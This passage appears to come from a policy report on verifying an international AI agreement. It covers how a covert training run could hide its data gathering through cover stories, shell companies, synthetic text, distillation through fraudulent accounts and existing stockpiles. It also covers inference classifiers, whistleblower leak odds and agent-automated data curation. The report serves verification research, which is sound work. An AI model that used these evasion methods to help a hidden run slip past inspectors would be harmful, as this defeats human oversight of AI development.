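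Environments may also leave no trace with a seller, because developers increasingly build their own, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Suppliers often sell the same environment to several customers, which gives them less reason to wonder about one more buyer. An exclusive sale costs four to five times as much. Suppliers also don't always know how customers use their products. When Barber and Denain asked one founder how customers divided their use between two kinds of training, he called the question "pretty hard to answer."

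### Purchases under each cover story

The table shows how well each cover story would explain a large purchase of each kind. The ratings are again inferences.

| Purchase | Serving an existing chatbot | Scientific computing | Small permitted models | Web search or archiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News and forum licenses | Well, if the service quotes them | Poorly | Well | Well |
| Books in bulk | Poorly | Poorly, except in the center's own field | Well | Well for an archive |
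| Specialist datasets | Partly | Well in the center's own field | Well | Partly |
| Expert answers and ratings | Well in small amounts | Very poorly | Well | Ratings well, written answers poorly |
| Reinforcement-learning environments | Only a small order | Very poorly | Well, up to a size that fits the declared runs | Very poorly |

No purchase is hard to explain for an operator that admits to training small models, except perhaps an excessive number of environment tasks.

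### Financial monitoring and customer checks

Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. They base the idea on the American system in which banks report suspicious transactions to a government office, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, and cite a case that ended in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

The same system would work less well for data. A bank sees who paid whom, when and how much, but usually not what the buyer received. The payments are also modest. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on books, far less than the roughly $19 billion that Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected spending on research computation in 2026. Most large payments to data suppliers would come from lawful developers, so a bank that flagged them all would produce a long list of innocent customers. Bank records would probably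 be more useful for checking a particular suspect, for example by showing that a supposed weather center had paid Mercor.

Data sellers know more about these purchases than banks do. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI* (2024), by Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, proposes that data vendors identify their customers and that both vendors and developers report their datasets. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) describes what such checks might involve for companies that rent out AI chips. The provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation and lists of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify the customer's ultimate owners, compare the customer with a profile of high-risk buyers and report any match to the government.

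Applied to data, the rule would work well for companies that supply expert answers and environments, because they negotiate each contract and already know in detail what the customer wants. It would work poorly for booksellers, since there are thousands of them and most never see a suspicious order. Exempting small orders would spare small shops, but a buyer could split a large order among many of them. Regular reports from suppliers would also give the authority a record of normal orders, which it could use to estimate how often innocent operators buy the same things.

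Hausenloy and colleagues recognize that customer checks are limited because data is easy to copy. The check covers only the first buyer, who can pass the file on without the seller's knowledge. Intermediaries can also keep the seller from knowing which developer the data is for. ISBNdb, which runs a book database, advertised a service to find between 1,000 and a million printed books for AI developers, and warned them that "the optics problem is real". It withdrew the offer after press coverage, and says the pages were a test of market interest and it never bought a book for AI training. Had the service operated, booksellers would have dealt with ISBNdb and might never have learned the developer's name. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the real buyer, as the main way around financial monitoring. Rules on ultimate ownership are meant to counter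 them, but depend on the country where the shell company is registered.

State ownership is a more serious obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the main threat to an agreement comes from well-resourced states. Such a state may already own a national library, a broadcaster, universities and publishing houses. It can move their archives to a covert project without a sale and assign civil servants or academics to write answers without hiring a contractor, so foreign banks and vendors would have nothing to report.

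Customer checks would therefore be most useful for things that a state project can't easily get at home. A Chinese project might want expert answers in English, recent Western textbooks or copies of American office software, and would probably have to get some of them from foreign suppliers. The request to de Vries was of this kind. It crossed a border and reached several sellers who had no loyalty to the buyer. If a rule had specified where to send such requests, an inspector might have seen it within days.

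## Training text written by other models

An operator with its own language models could have them write some of the text it would otherwise crawl or buy. Developers call such text synthetic data. If models could write a whole corpus, premise 2 (that gathering tokens leaves traces outside the project) would fail. But the operator would still need a capable enough model and, for most methods, some human text to start from.

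### How models write training text

The most common method is rewriting, in which a model restates a web page, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that rewriting gives more varied text than asking a large model to write from its own knowledge, and takes less computation because small models can do it.

Models also write exercises and solutions. *It's All Training* (2026), by the French company Pleias and several universities, describes SYNTH, a corpus that includes arithmetic problems built from about 3,000 templates. The developers changed the numbers in each template and had software recompute the answer, so nobody had to check the answers.

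Developers can also train models on successful attempts at tasks. For example, a model tries many times to fix a broken program, automatic tests identify the attempts that worked, and the transcripts of those attempts become training data. This requires task environments more than text, so it could replace some of the expert demonstrations that a project would otherwise commission.

### How much of a corpus can be synthetic

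Synthetic text already makes up a large part of some corpora. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* states that models generated more than 8 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens in Trinity Large's training mixture, mostly as web text.

In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) tested how large the synthetic share of training data can be. They trained many small models on 21 billion tokens each and averaged each model's scores on twelve tests. A model trained on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, scored 13.8. Models trained on mixtures of rewritten and original text scored higher at every synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent, and the best score, 16.8, came at 60 to 80 percent.

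Leaving out the original text lowered the score from 14.3 for an even mixture to 12.3 for synthetic text alone when pages were rewritten as tutorials, but hardly changed it when they were rewritten as math problems. Most of the loss was in everyday common sense and language understanding. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also compared natural, synthetic and mixed corpora, and Niklaus and colleagues read its results as agreeing with theirs. One danger is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose rare facts and unusual ways of writing.

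SYNTH is a more extreme case. Its developers turned about 80 million tokens of passages, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, into almost 80 billion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters trained only on SYNTH came within 4.7 points of a similar Chinese model, Qwen3-0.6B, on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, after far less training. The SYNTH model did much worse where broad knowledge of the web mattered. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored only 10.0, well below DCLM. The two teams used different tests, but both results suggest that tens of thousands of encyclopedia articles can't replace the web for training a general model.

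Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested how far rewriting could stretch a limited supply of human text. They gave each model a tenth of the human text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. Whenever a model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriting model to focus on what that model had not yet learned, while rewarding it for staying faithful to the source. Training on the rewrites was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens of fresh text as repeating the originals. At 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, it also beat training on the same amount of unique human text.

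If that held at the frontier, a project at the 71-trillion-token ceiling would need only about 7 trillion tokens of human text, less than half of FineWeb. But nobody has published such a test on a model anywhere near that size. The safer conclusion is that synthetic data can greatly reduce how much text a project must collect, but the project would still need a broad sample of human writing.

### Generating text on the operator's own chips

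Generating synthetic text takes little computation compared with a frontier training run. At 5,000 tokens a second per chip, 10 trillion tokens would take about 556,000 chip-hours, or 23 days on 1,000 chips. Niklaus and colleagues collected real rates, which the table applies to the same job.

| Generator | Tokens per H100-hour | Chip-hours for 10 trillion tokens | Days on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
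| Assumed rate | 18 million | 556,000 | 23 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | 33 million | 302,000 | 13 |
| Specially trained models (SYNTH) | 20 million | 500,000 | 21 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | under 2.5 million | over 4 million | over 167 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | about 1.1 million | about 9 million | about 380 |

The assumed rate is therefore reasonable for small generators but far too high for large ones. Small generators are enough for rewriting. Niklaus and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 produced slightly better training text than the 27-billion-parameter version. Even the slowest job in the table would take a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents less than a day.

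Inspectors looking for training would have trouble detecting the production of training text, because generating text is inference, which the draft treaty permits in declared facilities. A small model that generates text fits on one chip, so slowing the links between chips would not hinder it. Sixteen H100s, the most that may stay outside those facilities, would take two to four years to write 10 trillion tokens with a small model, so the work would probably happen on registered chips.

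A generation job would still look odd, because it reads documents from the operator's own storage and writes the results back there, whereas a chatbot's requests come from customers. The operator would also have to explain the volume. Writing 10 trillion tokens in 23 days means about 430 billion a day, which would imply more than 200 million daily users, assuming 2,000 tokens per user. A service with that many users could hide the job in its normal output, but one with a million users could not.

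Output that no user receives also has innocent causes. Many models write long private reasoning before they answer, and users see only a summary of it or none of it, so inspectors can't rely on comparing the text generated with the text sent out. Providers also process documents in bulk for business customers, which looks much like rewriting a training corpus. Inspectors would learn more by checking whether each batch of text belongs to a customer's request.

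Inspectors could more easily tell whether generated text is meant for training if they could see the requests that produced it. Scher proposes running classifiers over all inference on monitored chips to find AI systems doing forbidden research. The same classifiers could look for millions of instructions to rewrite a page as a textbook exercise. He warns that users can disguise their requests. If the operator claims to be doing scientific computing, though, inspectors would hardly need to read the requests, since a weather center has little reason to generate trillions of words.

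### Querying another company's model

A project may want better answers than its own models can write. It can get them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Rivals' models are most useful for reasoning, coding and multi-step tasks, where the generator's ability matters much more than it does for rewriting. Distillation again involves an outside party, because the company that runs the rival's model sees every request.

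In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all said that Chinese companies were harvesting their models' outputs, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A second account, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. These are its counts, by the company to which Anthropic attributed the traffic:

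| Company | February account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million (May–July 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May–July 2026) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count given |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July 2026) |
| Zhipu | | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July 2026) |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April 2026) |

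A single distillation request can look ordinary, so Anthropic recognized the campaigns by their pattern. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent near-identical prompts tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic then identified the companies from IP addresses, shared infrastructure and request metadata, sometimes with help from other firms. In DeepSeek's case, it used metadata to identify particular researchers.

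Distillation can also give early warning. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw the company move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. By contrast, evidence of Anthropic's book-scanning project and Meta's downloads took about two years to reach the public.

The figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check them. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and China has rejected the general accusation. Three American agencies support the accusation. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six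 companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic did not name. It advises American developers to share information, because the campaigns spread their requests over many providers to keep any one of them from seeing the whole campaign.

Distillation is common, which weakens it as evidence of a covert run. Since February, Anthropic has attributed distillation campaigns to seven laboratories, all known developers that release their models. If most AI companies distill from their rivals, catching another one doing it is little evidence that it is also training a forbidden model. But distillation traffic from an operator that claims to simulate proteins would be very hard to explain.

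The amount of text collected could help reveal covert training when an operator claims only to serve and update an old model. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, assuming 2,000 tokens each. The draft treaty allows an old model 10²³ FLOP of further training, enough to train a model with 49 billion active parameters, like DeepSeek's largest, on about 340 billion tokens. A campaign of Alibaba's size would barely fit within that limit, and one several times larger would suggest that the operator was planning more training than the treaty permits. However, the operator might have discarded most of the answers, and the exchanges may have been much longer or shorter than assumed.

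Either way, 300 billion tokens is less than 1 percent of the 33 trillion DeepSeek trained that model on. Distillation on the scale detected so far supplies post-training data but does not replace a pretraining corpus. The small volume can still matter, since Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

A project can also obtain a rival's outputs without querying the rival's model. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese developer, used transcripts bought from intermediaries that had logged their customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic would see only those customers' ordinary requests, so evidence identifying the buyer would have to come from the sale. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) calls such purchases hard to stop. Intermediaries also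 complicate attribution. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so inspectors who traced a campaign only as far as the proxy service could blame the wrong company. A project that can run a strong open-weight model on its own chips may not need to query an outside service at all.

### Limits on synthetic data in an agreement

Scher suggests that an agreement could limit the amount of AI-generated training data, the models allowed to generate it or the subjects it covers. Inspectors would run AI-text detectors over the data from declared runs. Before that, they would have to confirm that the operator had trained on the data it showed them, and Scher considers the methods for confirming this not yet ready for use.

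Restricting which models may generate data would do little to stop developers from rewriting text for training, since a model with a billion parameters is good enough for that and small models are easy to copy. The restriction might have more effect on generating difficult solutions and demonstrations, for which developers work hard to use the strongest models.

A limit on the amount depends on how well the detectors work. Suppose that a detector flags 1 percent of human documents and 70 percent of rewritten ones. In a corpus that is 40 percent synthetic, it would flag about 29 percent of documents, and inspectors could work backward to the true share:

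synthetic share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

But if the detector catches only 20 percent of the text from the operator's generator, it would flag 8.6 percent of the same corpus. Inspectors who still assumed a 70 percent detection rate would estimate that 11 percent of the corpus was synthetic. For an accurate estimate, they would need to know the detector's error rates for that generator, on text that had been through the operator's filters.

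Good training data is probably also harder to recognize. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 outputs from each of several small generators. Of the outputs from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with "Problem:", which would be easy to spot. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings, and models trained on its text scored higher. A developer who wants a better model therefore has reason to avoid the repetition that would make synthetic text easy to recognize, whether or not anyone is inspecting it.

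Finding synthetic text in training data doesn't show who generated it. Ordinary web crawls pick up pages written with chatbots, and anyone can download large synthetic datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of which came from datasets that Nvidia had released publicly, some of them synthetic.

Inspectors may learn more from the kind of text they find than from its origin. A search engine or archive has reason to keep billions of web pages, but not billions of pages rewritten as word problems with worked solutions. Like Iraq's growth medium in its oversized drums, such material is already in the form that the forbidden work requires, and it has few uses apart from training or studying language models. Inspectors would need access to the operator's storage to find it, and an operator that admits to training small models could still claim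 that the text was for those models.

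## Who prepares the data and what they would know

Even if every crawl and purchase looks ordinary, people have to turn the material into a corpus. Premise 4 is that those people know the purpose of the work or can infer it. To report a violation with confidence, a worker has to know that the text will be used to train a language model, roughly how large the training run will be, and that the operator has not declared the run. Many data workers would know they were preparing training text, but far fewer would know the size of the run or what the operator had told inspectors.

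### What each role reveals

No published study appears to have asked data workers how much they could work out from their tasks, so the judgments in this table are inferences from the kind of work they do.

| Role | What the person sees | Cover stories that explain the task | Can a narrow assignment hide the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl engineer | Which sites the crawler visits, how often, and what it keeps | Search or archiving, a chatbot that searches the web, small models | Usually |
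| Text extraction | Pages or scans in one format and the text recovered from them | All four | Yes |
| Filtering and quality scoring | What the team counts as a good document | Search, small models | For some filters |
| Mixture experiments | Trial models and their test scores | Small models | Only the size of the final run |
| Licensing and legal staff | Sellers, prices and the rights requested | Depends on the archive | If each sees one contract |
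| Synthetic data | Instructions to the generating model and the volume of text | Small models | Hardly |
| Managers of outside experts | The skills to be taught and the number of answers ordered | Small models, minor updates to a chatbot | Hardly |
| Environment builders | One simulated task and its scoring | Small models, tests of an existing chatbot | Partly |

People who extract text would learn the least. A programmer who improves software for reading scanned journals does the same work for a digital library as for a training corpus, and would not need to know where the text goes. Crawl engineers would learn a little more. A search engine has to revisit pages to stay current, and it uses the links between pages to rank them. An engineer told to fetch each page once and discard the links would have some reason to doubt that the company was building a search engine.

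Most filtering would also be useful to a search company, but one filter is hard to explain unless the data is for training a model. Developers delete training text that overlaps with the tests they will use to grade the model, so that a high score reflects ability rather than memory. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li et al., 2026) and *ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) both describe experiments on automated data work that include such a check. A search company has no reason to drop a page because it contains exam questions, so whoever writes that filter can tell that someone plans to train and test a model.

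The staff who run mixture experiments know about training because they train models themselves, but they may not know how big the final model will be. The trial models are small whatever the size of the final one. Even knowing the total number of tokens wouldn't be enough to tell, because Arcee trained a model with only a billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens. People who make synthetic text, commission expert answers or build environments also know that there is a model, because they have to specify what it should learn, but the specification for a small model might look much the same as for a large one.

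Lawyers usually need to know how a company will use a text before they can say whether the use is legal, so they are well-informed witnesses in a company that worries about copyright. However, duties of confidentiality may discourage them from speaking, and a state project might never consult them.

If the operator claims to train small permitted models, every task in the table looks ordinary, and the only things the workers don't know are the size of the run and what the operator declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partial remedy, whistleblower programs in which employees could confidentially see some of the claims their employer had made to inspectors. Suppose an operator had declared runs that used 8 trillion tokens in total, but a data engineer who read the declaration had helped prepare 30 trillion. She could report the mismatch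 without having seen the chips. The operator might say it was saving the rest for later, but inspectors would then have a specific question to ask.

### How many people

Several developers of open models publish contributor lists that name the people who worked on data. *K2-V2* (2025) and *K2-Horizon* come from overlapping teams. *Olmo 3* (2025) comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, and *Apertus* (2025) from a group of Swiss universities. *BeyondWeb*, the study of rewritten web text, credits everyone who took part. Some lists have a category for mid-training, an extra stage of training on more selective data between pretraining and post-training.

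| Project | People named for data work |
|---|---|
| *K2-V2* | 12 for pretraining and 7 for mid-training, 15 different people |
| *K2-Horizon* | 11 for pretraining, 17 for mid-training and 30 for post-training, 35 different people |
| *Olmo 3* | 14 for data curation, plus an overlapping group for mid- and post-training data |
| *Apertus* | 25 for pretraining |
| *BeyondWeb* | 29 for the whole project, including leaders and infrastructure engineers |

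The lists suggest that 15 to 35 people can handle the data for an open model, so assuming 50 for a covert frontier run is plausible. But the strongest models have far more contributors. Baker and colleagues count 287 names for GPT-4 (excluding Microsoft's staff), 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, but don't say how many worked on data. *K2-V2* names 38 people in all, 15 of whom worked on data. The same share of Llama 3's list would be about 210 people. This extrapolation is crude because large companies also employ many people on work a covert project could skip, such as product safety and image recognition.

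Contributor lists also leave out people who might know something. Baker and colleagues point to suppliers' staff, product teams and the workers who build and maintain data centers. The lists also rarely include contractors who write or rate answers, or the makers of public datasets that a developer reuses. Recruiters may learn a lot because they have to describe the job to candidates. *BeyondWeb* is unusual in thanking the two recruiters who assembled its team.

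Some contributors leave before the work is published. *Seed-Coder* (2025), on a coding model from ByteDance, marks at least eight contributors as having left the team. Former staff still know what they worked on, and their old employer has less influence over them. However, contributor lists can overstate how many people played a major role. *Apertus* marks only two of the 25 people it lists under pretraining data as key contributors.

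The lists also show how much the jobs overlap. Seven of the 35 people who worked on data for *K2-Horizon* worked on all three stages. For *K2-V2*, five of the 12 who prepared pretraining data also belonged to the group that trained the model, so they must have known its size. This overlap helps developers because someone who sees a training run go badly can fix the data. An operator could reduce the number of well-informed witnesses by keeping its data staff ignorant of the training, but it would lose much of that feedback and probably get a worse model. At least a few people would still have to know about both the data and the training.

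### Who speaks up

According to *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (2026), employees and contractors are likely to see many of the risks of advanced AI before auditors, regulators or the public do. Most evidence on which insiders report problems comes from other industries.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers between 1978 and 2020. At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers were insiders, and about four fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. At least 87 percent acted partly for moral reasons, and 27 percent partly for money. Employers retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of them. At least two thirds still made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

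At least 90 percent of these whistleblowers understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing before they reported it, which may count against premise 4. If whistleblowers usually need that understanding, a worker who has only a suspicion is unlikely to come forward, and dividing the work well would remove most of the potential witnesses, even if many of them wonder about the project. But the sample can't show whether they need it, because it contains only people whose reports succeeded and became famous. Anyone who reported a vague suspicion without success would be missing.

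Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organization, and at least 83 percent eventually went to an outsider. In a covert project, reporting internally first could endanger the whistleblower, because it would alert the people hiding the training run before any inspector heard of it.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), an organization that advises insiders, keeps a record of cases at AI companies. Its *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, of which it classes 16 as related to AI safety. The classification is loose, since the 16 include a report on delays to OpenAI's data-center plans, and three of them relied mainly on government officials or people close to government. None revealed a hidden training run. But one came from more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, who described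 users' requests for child sexual abuse material and said the company had not reported them to the authorities. These workers, whose job is to review and label text, knew about the problem because they had read the conversations.

Suchir Balaji, a researcher at OpenAI for nearly four years, helped gather and organize the web data used to pretrain GPT-4. In October 2024, about two months after he left, he told the New York Times that he believed the company's use of copyrighted text was illegal, and he set out his reasoning on his own website. By his account, he had at first assumed that OpenAI was free to use the data, and thought harder about it after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. He had always known what the data was for, but he changed his mind about whether collecting it was lawful. If an agreement plainly forbade the training, someone in his position might recognize the violation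 sooner. His disclosure came more than a year and a half after GPT-4 was released, which would be too late to stop a forbidden run.

### The chance of a leak

The chance that somebody talks depends on how many people know, how long they know it, and how likely each of them is to reveal it in a given year. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, combined these to test whether large supposed conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. He assumed that one leak, deliberate or accidental, exposes the secret. When the yearly chance per person is small, his formula comes to approximately

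chance of a leak ≈ 1 − exp(−pNt)

where p is the chance that one person reveals the secret in a year, N the number of people who know it and t the number of years.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that became public: PRISM, a surveillance program of the US National Security Agency; the Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was, and calculated p from that. The lowest estimate, from PRISM, was 4.09 per million people per year, and the estimate from the FBI case was about sixty times higher.

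As a rough comparison, AIWI's count of 16 disclosures a year would be a rate of 1,600 per million staff, assuming the leading laboratories had about 10,000 staff between them. The table applies the three rates to data teams of different sizes over two years.

| Yearly rate per million people | 10 people | 50 people | 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 (PRISM) | 0.008% | 0.04% | 0.16% |
| 245 (FBI forensics) | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |
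| 1,600 (AI laboratories) | 3% | 15% | 47% |

For fifty people over two years, the estimate ranges from 0.04 to 15 percent. Almost all of that range comes from uncertainty about p, so better estimates of the team's size would narrow it only slightly.

The data team also adds less to the risk of a leak if many other people know the project's purpose. If 250 others know and everyone leaks at the highest rate, the chance of a leak is about 55 percent without the data staff and about 62 percent with 50 of them. Data staff add the most risk in a project that keeps nearly everyone else ignorant, but such a project would probably try to keep them ignorant too.

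None of the three rates was measured on a secret like this one. Grimes deliberately kept his figures low. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer could have known of the program. If only 1,000 did, the rate would be about thirty times higher. But he could use only secrets that had come out, and the average would be lower if he could have counted those that have held for decades. AIWI selected the cases behind the laboratory rate and missed any that never reached the press. That rate also describes people who risked their jobs by speaking to reporters, whereas staff on a secret state project could be risking prison.

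Several things would lower the rate for a state project. The state could choose staff for their loyalty and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues regard a small, well-vetted and closely watched team as the main weakness of verification that relies on people. In a team of fifteen, an anonymous tip offers little protection because the leaders can work out who knew the details. Companies already search for leakers this way. AIWI records a report that OpenAI gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and documents and had it compare them with published stories. Staff might also see nothing wrong in the work, particularly if they believed that a rival state was doing the same.

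Other pressures would raise it. An agreement would make the work a violation, and Scher expects criminal penalties and stigma to cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. The people who stayed would be less easily troubled by the work, but someone who learned later what the project was might be troubled more easily. The draft treaty's offer of asylum for whistleblowers and their families would help, and rewards might too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people whose tips lead to penalties 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, and Scher puts its total payments since 2010 at more than $2 billion.

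The rates above leave out leaks that never become public. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, argues that organizations underestimate how many insiders work against them because the best are never caught. An engineer who passes documents to a foreign intelligence service would not appear in AIWI's count or in Grimes's examples, but the service could tell the verification authority what it learned. For a state secret, recruiting insiders like this, and departures like the Iraqi general's, may matter more than tips to reporters.

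The formula also treats people as independent of one another. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, Grimes describes the process as memoryless, so the risk at any moment doesn't depend on what happened before. Neither assumption fits real teams. The 30 annotation workers at xAI gave one reporter a single story, so counting them as 30 separate leaks would be misleading. A vetted team might keep quiet for years until one decision upset many of its members at once.

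When an operator hires steadily or loses staff, the number of people who know changes. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced his formula for this situation and left his results for constant numbers unchanged. For small leak rates, the corrected formula amounts to counting person-years of knowledge. If a tenth of a 50-person team left every six months and the operator replaced them, former staff would add about 20 person-years to the team's 100 over two years. At the laboratory rate, that raises the chance of a leak from 15 to about 17 percent.

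But if the data work takes six months and training starts immediately afterward, a warning has to come within those six months to precede the run. For 50 people at the laboratory rate, the chance of that is about 4 percent.

A leak also has to reach someone who believes it. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to only 47 people, though the comparison is rough because awards usually concern tips from earlier years. Because the draft treaty limits inspections, the authority would have to sort good tips from bad very carefully. A data worker could be especially useful here because she could name files, sellers or sites that other evidence might confirm.

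### Automation of data work

Fewer people need to know about a project if software does some of the work. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could weaken every verification method that relies on staff. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. Data work could be among the first parts to be automated, and three groups of researchers tested this in 2026.

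Kang and colleagues gave coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves, a pool of 665,000 questions about images with which to train a model. The agents had to choose 10,000 of these examples to train the model to answer such questions. An agent could inspect the data, write a selection program, see how the resulting model did on eight tests, and try again up to ten times. Random selection scored 31.9 on average, and the two best methods designed by people scored 33.3 and 33.2. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, averaged 33.7. It got 59 percent of the benefit of using the whole pool from about 1.5 percent of the examples.

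Fewer than ten of more than 500 attempts crashed because of the agents. But the agents mostly adjusted proportions or length limits and seldom tried a different kind of method, even when the researchers gave them a list of ideas. They did better when their instructions, which a person still had to design, required them to cite a published method and adapt it at every step. With those instructions, one agent devised a policy that beat the published methods using a tenth of the data.

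*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried the same approach on pretraining text. Its agent wrote programs to select about 2.6 percent of the documents in a 400-billion-token corpus from Nvidia. The agent tested each program by training tiny models for about ten minutes on four H100s, and revised it for up to 200 steps. The best programs beat several human-designed filters, but so did selecting documents at random, probably because Nvidia had already filtered the corpus heavily. The gains over random selection were small. On 22 tests, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 0.273 when trained on the agent's selection and 0.261 when trained on a random one, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs.

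Wang and colleagues tested something closer to real post-training, in which a model must improve in several subjects at once. Their agents searched Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, for material on mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code, and then trained small models on what they chose. After five rounds, the best agent's most promising models had gained an average of 2.3 points on tests the agent had never seen. The second agent's models gained 0.6, and those of the third, which ran on an open model from DeepSeek, lost 0.3. Gains in medicine often came with losses in mathematics. In seven of nine cases, the model from the final round was not the best one, so the agents didn't reliably keep improving their models.

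These results show that agents can already do part of the work of filtering and mixture teams, on small models and with data that people had collected and mostly cleaned. None of the three experiments had an agent crawl the web, negotiate a license, recruit experts or assemble trillions of tokens. If agents took over the tasks they have managed so far, the first staff an operator could do without would include the people who run trial models. They are among the best-informed potential witnesses because they know for certain that training is going on. If the number of data staff who understood the project fell from 50 to 10, the chance of a leak over two years at the laboratory rate would fall from 15 to 3 percent.

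Agents also create evidence that people do not. In Kang and colleagues' setup, every attempt left its program, a list of the data it had chosen, the test scores and a note on what the agent planned to try next. Unless the operator had deleted these records, inspectors with access to its storage could read them more easily than they could question loyal engineers. An operator that used another company's agent would also reveal much of the project to that company, just as distillation reveals the requests. The strongest agent in both comparisons, Claude Code, ran on a model that only Anthropic and its partners can host. But in Kang and colleagues' comparison, the open model Qwen3.5 scored 33.2, half a point behind Claude Code, so an operator with its own chips would lose little by avoiding outside providers.

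Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of requiring that automated engineers be trained to refuse forbidden work and report it. They recognize that an operator could remove this behavior or never build it in. However, someone would have to remove it, and that person would know exactly what the project was hiding.

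## What data already held makes unnecessary

Premise 5 is that the project cannot rely on data it already holds. This is the weakest of the five premises, because pretraining text makes up nearly all of a corpus by volume and is also the data an operator is most likely to have before anyone starts looking. A stockpile means data, or models trained on it, that the operator held before the agreement or before suspicion arose. It weakens the evidence from both witnesses and traces. The people who gathered the text may have done so years earlier for a lawful product, and so would have nothing to report.

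### Four kinds of stockpile

Established developers already have data from past crawls and purchases. DeepSeek had just over 32 trillion tokens ready for its 2026 models, within the range that a covert frontier run would plausibly need. Anthropic destroyed the books it bought, but scans can be used to train any number of later models.

Public archives and open corpora are available to newcomers too. Common Crawl has collected more than 10 petabytes since 2008, and anyone can download them free from Amazon's servers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens before filtering. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the month's crawl added 2.14 billion pages. Common Crawl also publishes the plain text of each crawl, already extracted from the page code.

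Other groups have turned such archives into corpora that are nearly ready for training. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes what is probably the largest multilingual one, built from 7.2 petabytes of crawls by Common Crawl and the Internet Archive, another nonprofit that preserves web pages.

| Open corpus | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion | Web text in nearly 200 languages, a little over half of it English |
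| FineWeb and FineWeb 2 | 22 trillion | Web text, 78 percent of it English |
| MultiSynt/MT | 4.8 trillion | Machine translations of 155 million English documents into 36 languages |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | Text that its makers describe as free of proprietary material |

(The figure for translations comes from *MultiSynt/MT* (2026). The corpora overlap, since most of them draw on Common Crawl, so their sizes don't add up to a total.)

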